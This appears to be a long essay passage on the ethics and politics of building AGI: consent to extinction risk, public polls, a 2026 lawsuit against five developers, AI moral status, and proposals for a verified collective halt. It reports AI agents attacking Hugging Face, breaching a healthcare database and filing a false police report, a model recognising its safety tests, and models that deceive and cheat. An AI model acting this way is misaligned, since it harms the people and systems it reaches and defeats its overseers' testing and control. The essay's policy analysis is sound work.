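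This standard is weaker than it may sound, because it lets a majority expose a minority to a risk of death. Democracies already do that on a smaller scale when they set speed limits. A harder problem is who gets to vote. Most of the leading developers are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people a catastrophe could kill. Children can't vote anywhere, though they have the most years to lose.

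### Vaccination, nuclear power and geoengineering

Vaccination passes Hansson's test fairly easily. The person who takes the small risk also gets the protection, and in most countries adults can refuse. But consent isn't complete, because the weakened virus in oral polio vaccine can spread to people who never took it and, very rarely, paralyse someone. Health authorities have accepted this because polio paralysed far more people, including those who would have refused the vaccine.

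Nuclear power is a closer analogy to AGI because nobody living near a reactor can refuse its risks individually. A country can refuse them collectively. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. But a national vote doesn't include everyone at risk. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 contaminated reindeer herds in Sweden, and the herders had no say in Soviet energy policy and got no electricity from the reactor.

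Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest comparison to building AGI in the literature. A government that sprayed reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet but also weaken the rains that farmers in another country depend on. Nobody could opt out, and no institution could consent on behalf of everyone. The government could at least compensate those farmers, start with a small amount, and phase out the spraying if the results were bad.

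AGI does worse than geoengineering on both counts if the danger is extinction, since nobody would be left to compensate or to change course. It might still satisfy the part of Hansson's principle about advantage, because taking the risk could be in most people's interest if superintelligence offered them centuries of healthy life. Fairness would be much harder to achieve, because people in countries without AI companies would share the risk of extinction while most of the profits went elsewhere. At a minimum, a fair system would have to give them a reliable share of the benefits.

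### Who has to prove what

People have risked everyone's lives before. As physicists prepared the first nuclear test in 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report, dated a year after the test, still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with the 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model even though the report concluded only that it was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that more research was needed.

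The atmosphere can't ignite in this way, and GPT-4 didn't escape human control. But good outcomes don't show that the decisions were sound, because the people who made them didn't know how things would turn out. Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it.

Klotz reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether general intelligence is as valuable as its builders assume. The animals that survived the mass extinction 66 million years ago tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the reasons they survived. He also cites a study that found mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction. He infers that nobody has established the long-term value of general intelligence, so those who want to create more of it should have to show that the risks are manageable.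 He reads the precautionary principle as a rule about the burden of proof rather than an outright prohibition of AGI.

The evolutionary evidence only weakly supports this rule. Large brains endanger mammals because they go with long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters, none of which applies to software. Klotz also acknowledges that the ancient lineages he admires are the ones that happened to survive, while many others without general intelligence died out. Developers should bear the burden for better reasons: they choose to create the risk, expect to profit from it, and know more about their systems than anyone else.

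Nobody can yet prove that AGI would be safe or that it would be disastrous, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose. A drug company can meet its burden by running trials on volunteers, but a risk to the whole planet can't be tested on a sample first. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A law requiring proof that the risk of extinction was below, say, one in a million would in practice ban AGI until the science improved.

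In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) warns that a civilisation could be too cautious and block a risky technology that it later needed to survive. Klotz says the most compelling objection he faces is a version of this one, that intelligence might one day deflect an asteroid or prevent some other extinction. He replies that intelligence has so far created such dangers faster than it has produced ways to control them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that strong versions of the precautionary principle seem to forbid every option, since doing nothing also has risks.

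### People who never agreed to wait

If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, as Bostrom supposes, then each year of delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths, and the people who died wouldn't have agreed to the delay. An argument from consent therefore seems to count against a pause as well as against building AGI.

A common answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Disease would kill the people who died during a delay, whereas a developer whose system destroyed humanity would have killed everyone. This distinction is reasonable for a company deciding whether to build AGI, but it does less to justify a government ban. A state that outlawed a cure for cancer couldn't excuse itself by saying that cancer had killed the patients, and a ban on AGI would likewise stop others from trying to save people.

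States withhold promising drugs until trials are complete, and some patients die waiting. Many countries make an exception for the terminally ill, who may try an unproven drug if they accept the danger. The exception makes sense because those patients risk only their own lives. A dying person may be willing to gamble on superintelligence too, but that gives her no right to impose the risk on the other people a launch would endanger, such as a healthy child on another continent.

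She does have a claim to be heard. A vote about delay should take her interests as seriously as the child's, and a government that chose to wait would owe her an explanation of why it was waiting and when the delay might end. The case for democratic consent is therefore just as strong when we count the people who would die during a delay, though their interests are a reason to doubt that voters would always choose to wait.

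### What the public says

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Aguirre runs the institute, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Under this proposal, scientists would judge how dangerous the technology is, and the public would decide whether to accept that danger. The statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough or in which countries, and it doesn't cover AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

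The institute commissioned its own poll to accompany the statement. Pew Research Center and Gallup also polled Americans about AI in 2025, and YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | A law requiring developers to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
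| YouGov | Same poll | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 American adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour; 9% preferred the fastest development |
| Pew | June 2025, 5,023 American adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited; 10% more excited than concerned |
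| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

All five results point towards caution, but they measure different things. Among YouGov respondents, support for requiring proof of safety was 27 percentage points higher than support for a ban, although no developer can currently provide that proof. The institute's 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never accept it, so it can't show majority support for a permanent ban. Pew's question doesn't mention superintelligence, and someone could answer it while thinking about chatbots in schools.

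Wording can also influence answers. Few people will say they oppose safety, and "smarter-than-human" may call to mind a rival rather than a tool. A question that mentioned cures for cancer, or Chinese developers who would continue regardless, would probably find less support for a ban. Gallup's question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, slower development. ControlAI and the institute both campaign on the subject, so their questions deserve close reading, but that doesn't make their results wrong. All these polls came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so opinion may have changed.

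It is also unclear how much people know when they answer. Mandel describes a 2023 study in which 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The figures are close, but he says it is unclear why they agree. The graduates might have understood the experts' arguments or just picked a small number.

A poll doesn't establish consent, whatever its result, because respondents spend only a few seconds on a hypothetical question and their answers don't bind anyone. A surgeon has to stop when a patient refuses an operation, but a laboratory in California can carry on as before when 60% of British adults tell a pollster that they want a ban. A poll that found 60% in favour of superintelligence likewise wouldn't authorise anyone to build it.

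Although elections have real consequences, their results are weak evidence of what level of risk the public accepts, because each voter makes a single choice that combines many issues. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, an Associated Press report, says that the Democrats who won back control of Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate AI, but some of their voters presumably cared more about something else.

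### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) says that the companies "must be stopped". *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. The order would also prohibit work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

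The case rests on a California law against unfair business practices. The groups argue that the companies violate the state's policies on safe AI development and on protecting computers from unauthorised access. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment. To show that they were harmed themselves, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. Athrappully reports that they also cite a California law that bars developers from defending themselves by saying that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

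Besides the Hugging Face attack, the complaint alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack a university library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these accounts are accurate, people have already borne risks they never accepted, though the harm was far less severe than extinction.

The complaint relies heavily on what the executives have said and sometimes overstates it. It accuses the companies of putting "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including everyone's death. Amodei's estimate of about 25% was for AI going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people would survive. Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015. Still, these statements make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody warned them.

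The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies quote a warning in Anthropic's share-registration filing of 10 November that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list many remote dangers in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. But if the warning is correct, the victims of a very large accident couldn't count on compensation.

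Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that policy should cover the whole industry rather than a single developer, Hindustan Times reports. The nonprofits' suit names five companies, which partly answers that objection, but it leaves out developers elsewhere.

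Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. A judge can't give or withhold consent for the public, but an injunction could stop the companies from settling the matter before legislators decide, and a court could lift it later if it proved to be a mistake.

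### Whether AGI would have interests of its own

An AGI might also have interests that count. This depends less on its intelligence than on whether it is conscious, because a system could do most cognitive work without feeling anything. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether machines can be conscious. If they can, an AGI might suffer, and benefits to people wouldn't automatically justify creating it.

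Klotz reviews several positions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the creators of such a system to parents, who bring a child into existence without its consent and so owe it special care. Joanna Bryson argues instead that people have a duty not to build machines to which they would owe anything, because caring for the machines would take resources from people. Thomas Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because such consciousness could lead to suffering on a huge scale.

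Scale matters because software is easy to copy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can suffer, and a company runs a million copies of it in conditions that would make a conscious system miserable. The expected number of suffering minds is then 10,000. The same arithmetic would favour building AGI if the copies were likely to enjoy their existence, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether they would.

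Danaher proposes that a system deserves moral status if it behaves in the same ways as beings that already have it. This test avoids having to look for consciousness directly, but it works poorly for systems whose behaviour developers can shape, because a company could train the same model to plead for its life or to insist that it feels nothing.

Moral status would also complicate the effort to keep AGI under control. Shutting down a system, or retraining it when it resists correction, might be a serious wrong if the system is a person, even if it would be a sensible precaution with a tool. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, worries that developers could create minds in continuous mental suffering, particularly if people prevented them from changing their own motivations. He calls the question extremely urgent, but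 thinks developers with good intentions shouldn't hold back too much, because less scrupulous ones are already building AGI. This argument assumes that good intentions would make the systems' lives better, but a kind developer who couldn't tell whether a system was suffering might cause as much misery as a careless one.

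## Would refusing to build it change anything?

Developers often say that refusing to build AGI would be pointless for them. They may mean that AGI is inevitable, that one developer's absence would make no difference because others would carry on, or that governments couldn't enforce a halt even if they agreed on one. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A fishing crew that stays in port won't save a cod stock, because other crews will catch the fish, but a quota that binds every crew may.

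### Whether AGI is inevitable

Inventors often invent the same thing independently. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day, so people would have had telephones soon even if Bell had given up. Similarly, if one company refused to build AGI, another might still build it soon, since several are working towards it with similar methods.

But Bell and Gray could work with a few assistants, while frontier developers need tens of billions of dollars, permission to build huge data centres, and chips that only a handful of firms can make. Investors or governments could withhold any of these. People also sometimes abandon technologies that work. No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since Concorde retired in 2003, partly because it was expensive to run and many countries objected to the noise.

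The claim that someone will eventually build AGI is more plausible than the claim that someone will build it by 2035, but it gives nobody a reason to build AGI now. Inevitability would also undermine the case for building. If AGI will arrive at the same time whatever a company does, so will any medicines AGI might discover, and the company can't count them as a benefit of its work. To justify building AGI, the company has to claim that its presence changes something, such as how safe AGI is when it arrives.

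### When others would do it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks his country shouldn't sponsor the research, but knows an equally good candidate will take the job if he turns it down.

In another example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers that tiny harms still count, in proportion to their share of the total. An engineer who is one of thousands at an AI company therefore can't excuse herself by saying that her work hardly matters.

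The scientist's excuse is harder to dismiss, because the weapons would exist either way. But when someone refuses to do the work, others rarely replace all of it. Suppose that AGI is five years away, that progress is proportional to the amount of research, and that one developer does a fifth of that research. If that developer closed and nobody took over its work, AGI would arrive 15 months later. If rivals hired enough of its staff and attracted enough of its investors to make up four-fifths of the loss, the delay would still be about two and a half months. The delay might give safety researchers valuable time, though people who need AGI's medical benefits would also have to wait.

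Refusing can also change what other people think is acceptable. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after he learned that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb. His departure didn't stop the project, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

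Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have worked faster. Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns went mainstream after it, and Amodei called for a slowdown within days. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. But Amodei gives other reasons for his change of mind, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people.

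Even if refusing changed nothing, taking part could still be wrong. A captain who carried slaves across the Atlantic couldn't excuse himself by saying that another ship would have taken them. If the excuse worked for AGI, OpenAI and Anthropic could each point to the other, and neither would be responsible for what they had done together. A developer who thinks building AGI is wrong therefore can't justify taking part on the grounds that others would build it anyway, though this doesn't show that building it is wrong.

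A developer who would prefer that nobody built AGI yet should at least be ready to stop if the others do. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Amodei said that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such promises require very little of a developer until somebody seriously offers to pause or slow down.

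### Whether careful developers should stop alone

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best, but he opposes a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously to stop even if nobody else does. He thinks a worldwide pause probably won't happen. In that case, humanity would depend on the most careful developers to solve alignment while they race, and those developers are the most likely to have stopped.

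In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that much of humanity's chance may depend on this fallback. But he thinks that if a few people publicly stopped, a pause would be more likely and the fallback might even improve. He also fully rejects the argument that a harmful act is fine if someone else would do it.

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that AGI from a careful developer carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and AGI from a careless one carries 40%. If the careful developer stays in the race and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 40% to 30%. But if its presence speeds up the race enough to add more than 10 percentage points to both risks, the overall risk would be lower if it left. Nobody can measure these quantities, and a company with a valuable product has a strong motive to guess in its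 own favour.

### Amodei's case for building more slowly

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that the risk of AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, so a careful company can lower it across the industry. He says such a company can publish safety techniques that others adopt, attract recruits with responsible practices, which gives competitors a reason to match them, and give the public detailed analyses of the dangers. He calls this a "race to the top". On this view, a careful company that refused to build AGI would leave the industry less safe.

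Amodei (2026) nonetheless wants progress to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says he was convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by the Hugging Face attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar goals could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

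Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

His September plan had three steps. Developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could talk to employees directly. Infobae reports that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports but couldn't delete a finding just for being unfavourable. Companies would need government help with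 the second step, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law.

In November he proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Risk assessment: developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
2. Testing and auditing: the law would require tests of the models and audits.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer would admit outsiders with access like an employee's.
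4. Speed limits on recursive self-improvement: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing the frontier: developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models as capabilities improve.

Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, who found in November that its models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says the company will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

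He still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The danger from authoritarian states is a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to reject a halt that includes them. The benefits of AI count against giving it up for good, but much less against waiting until it is safer. So Amodei's rejection of a halt that everyone joined depends mainly on his belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, and would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part.

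### What Anthropic's restraint amounts to

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to drive more slowly, while Häggström thinks the only sensible response is to stop. He calculates that if a takeover is six generations of models away, waiting 14 days for each generation would delay it by only 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever competitors do.

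On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with older models during each wait. Anthropic's version may be useful as a trial of the rule, but it gains very little time.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for the training run or will see when the run begins. Alignment and security research are exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as either. METR's evaluators could in principle check both the schedule and the exemptions, but Mowshowitz says developers haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

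Competition explains why no company has gone much further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI added to its safety rules that it might relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it although the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

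The policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings. His evidence, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes deals for $500 billion of computing and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists seem broadly accurate. Anthropic has given up some revenue for safety, but it has invested on a scale that makes sense only if it expects to keep building more capable systems.

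Calvin's most serious charge is about lobbying. Anthropic gave several congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly and in exchange for a very strong national standard, and that the company would revise the draft.

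Amodei's November essay conflicts with that draft, since he writes that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further. He may have changed his position after the criticism. It would be unfair to call his support for regulation a pretence. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that he publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have spared his company a good deal of regulation. The next version of Anthropic's bill will be better evidence of what the company wants than either essay.

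### What inspectors would watch

A collective halt would remove the excuse that others will carry on, but only if each side could tell whether the others had stopped. Inspectors would begin with chips, since the most capable models require enormous numbers of them. Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would take about 290 days to reach Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^27 operations. They would use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so a government would struggle to hide the site. A secret laboratory with 1,000 chips would need almost 80 years to do the same run.

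Better software would gradually weaken this check. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, then after six years the secret laboratory could train an equally capable model in about 40 days. Governments would therefore have to lower the limit repeatedly or restrict research that improves the software.

Satellites and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is doing. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, but satellites could check those caps by counting missile silos. The newspaper adds that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect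 them from a distance.

This is a strong objection to relying on satellites, but later arms agreements also used on-site inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles placed American inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors outside an American one. Inspectors at a data centre could keep a register of chips, check the connections between them, and have the operator rerun random samples of its recorded work to see whether the results matched. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants for safety reasons could do some of this. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also suggested tracking progress by its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Rivals could rely on that figure only if someone they trusted had checked it.

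Another idea is to make chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. Thousands of chips have to keep exchanging updates to train a large model, whereas separate groups of chips can run copies of a finished model with little contact. A manufacturer could therefore limit how quickly chips communicate with others outside a small group. People could then keep using AI without the chips' owners being able to train a stronger model.

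Training a model can't be fully separated from running it, because modern training includes long periods in which the model attempts tasks, which requires running it, and learns from the results. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections. And such limits wouldn't affect the millions of ordinary AI chips that companies already own, so inspectors would still have to track those.

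### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example of a collective halt. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. People would keep access to today's safe applications, and the halt would last until developers could go further without the risks of extinction, war and misuse.

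The limits on research make the agreement more durable, because they slow the software progress that would otherwise help small laboratories evade the cap. They are also much harder to enforce than the cap, because researchers may be able to devise a better algorithm without the power lines and other infrastructure that make a data centre hard to hide. Governments would also have to decide which papers and conversations counted as dangerous.

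Abecassis compares the proposed coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union formed one in 1941, despite two decades of hostility. But Germany had already bombed British cities and invaded Soviet territory, so neither government needed persuading of the threat. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but a government that put the risk at 2% might see its rival as the greater threat.

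The New Indian Express describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of what happens when one state is ahead. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the trailing state races to catch up. According to the model, this changes if the trailing state becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it gets fewer chips. Export controls could still give the leader more time to work on safety, but they wouldn't persuade anyone that the danger was real. Sharing evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might be more useful for that.

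### Cloning, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

People have held back from powerful or profitable technologies before, though never from one quite like AGI.

| Technology | Rules | Result | What made restraint easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Bans in dozens of countries, but no binding world treaty | No confirmed birth of a cloned person | Little profit and no military value |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Nine nuclear states, when President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 in the 1970s | Bomb fuel is scarce and hard to make |
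| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Countries have phased out about 99% of them | Companies could sell substitutes |

Human cloning is the best evidence that moral disapproval can stop a field. Disapproval didn't stop the scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. But a Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists condemned his work instead of copying it. Investors and governments, however, expect AGI to make companies rich and countries powerful, which a cloned baby wouldn't have done.

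The nuclear treaty shows that inspectors can help contain a technology with great military value, although it came only after five states had the bomb, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Nine nuclear states are far better than 25, but an agreement on superintelligence would fail if even one state built an uncontrollable one. Bomb fuel also has few other uses, while the chips that train frontier models can run a hospital's software. A thief can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with uranium.

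The ozone agreement is the most successful of the three, and it worked partly because cheating left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air samples can't reveal a training run, but the agreement also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a coalition could do something similar with advanced chips. Tool AI might replace AGI as substitute chemicals replaced the banned ones, if it gave companies enough of what they hoped to earn from AGI.

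These cases show that people sometimes refuse to build a technology they could build, but not that a halt to AGI would hold for decades, because none of the technologies was at once highly profitable, militarily valuable and easy to copy.

### The dangers of a halt

Rodriguez points out that during a halt people could keep using current systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that businesses are still far from making full use of them. The main drawbacks would be the lost benefits of stronger systems and the side effects of enforcement.

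Anyone who cheated would gain more the longer the halt lasted, because everyone else would have stopped. Development could also jump when the halt ended. If nobody restricted software research and efficiency tripled each year, developers could use 27 times as much effective computation after a three-year halt as before it, even without any new chips. A change that safety researchers would normally have three years to study might arrive in a single training run. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit in small steps, with tests at each step, but companies and armies would press them to go faster.

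Also restricting the software research would make the jump smaller, but governments would then have to monitor scientists as well as data centres. This is an awkward choice for anyone who fears both superintelligence and oppressive states. The officials doing the monitoring might also control any advanced AI that the agreement exempted for security.

In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly a government can act. Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on a Friday evening. Officials cited a way around Fable's safeguards. By Mowshowitz's account, this amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and it revealed only weaknesses that older models could also find easily.

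Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, calls the reasons for the ban "boneheaded" but welcomes the precedent, because nobody can now say that governments are unable to pause AI. Prakash Narayanan, who discussed the ban with him, saw in it the beginnings of "a small tyranny", with officials using unclear powers selectively. The ban shows that a government can make a company in its own territory withdraw a product, but it is little evidence that a government could stop secret training, especially abroad. It also shows why powers over AI need clear rules and a right of appeal.

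Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a more limited approach. Governments would decide in advance what level of automated AI research was likely to be dangerous. If developers crossed it, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, such as better verification technology. The approach is sensible as long as the danger comes gradually. If progress accelerated suddenly, governments might not recognise the threshold until developers had passed it.

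### Laws, accords and the two governments

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the strictest measures in Congress. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would be easy to enforce but is poorly targeted, since it would block a data centre for hospital records and leave developers free to train stronger models in existing data centres.

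In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets the systems themselves. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and require efforts to reach international agreements. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* quotes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

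The ban is broader than its name implies. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AGI usually means a system that matches people, so the bill would permanently ban AGI too. A prosecutor might argue that some current models qualify. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what most supporters of a ban fear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

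The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord may make such practices more common, but it gives no government the power to punish a company that ignores it and doesn't commit anyone to slow down.

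Trump rejected the slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax" soon after Amodei's first essay, according to the New Indian Express, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company had endorsed Amodei's plan. But his government agreed with China in September to hold talks on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

China hasn't publicly backed a halt either. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described the call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China's agreement to talks about incidents is little evidence of whether it would agree to a pause, because the talks don't require it to accept any limit.

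Part of Amodei's plan makes the Chinese suspicion easier to understand. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while democratic countries slow down. He also proposes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. Chinese officials would have to believe that the full pause was a real offer from a country trying to keep its lead over them at every lower level.
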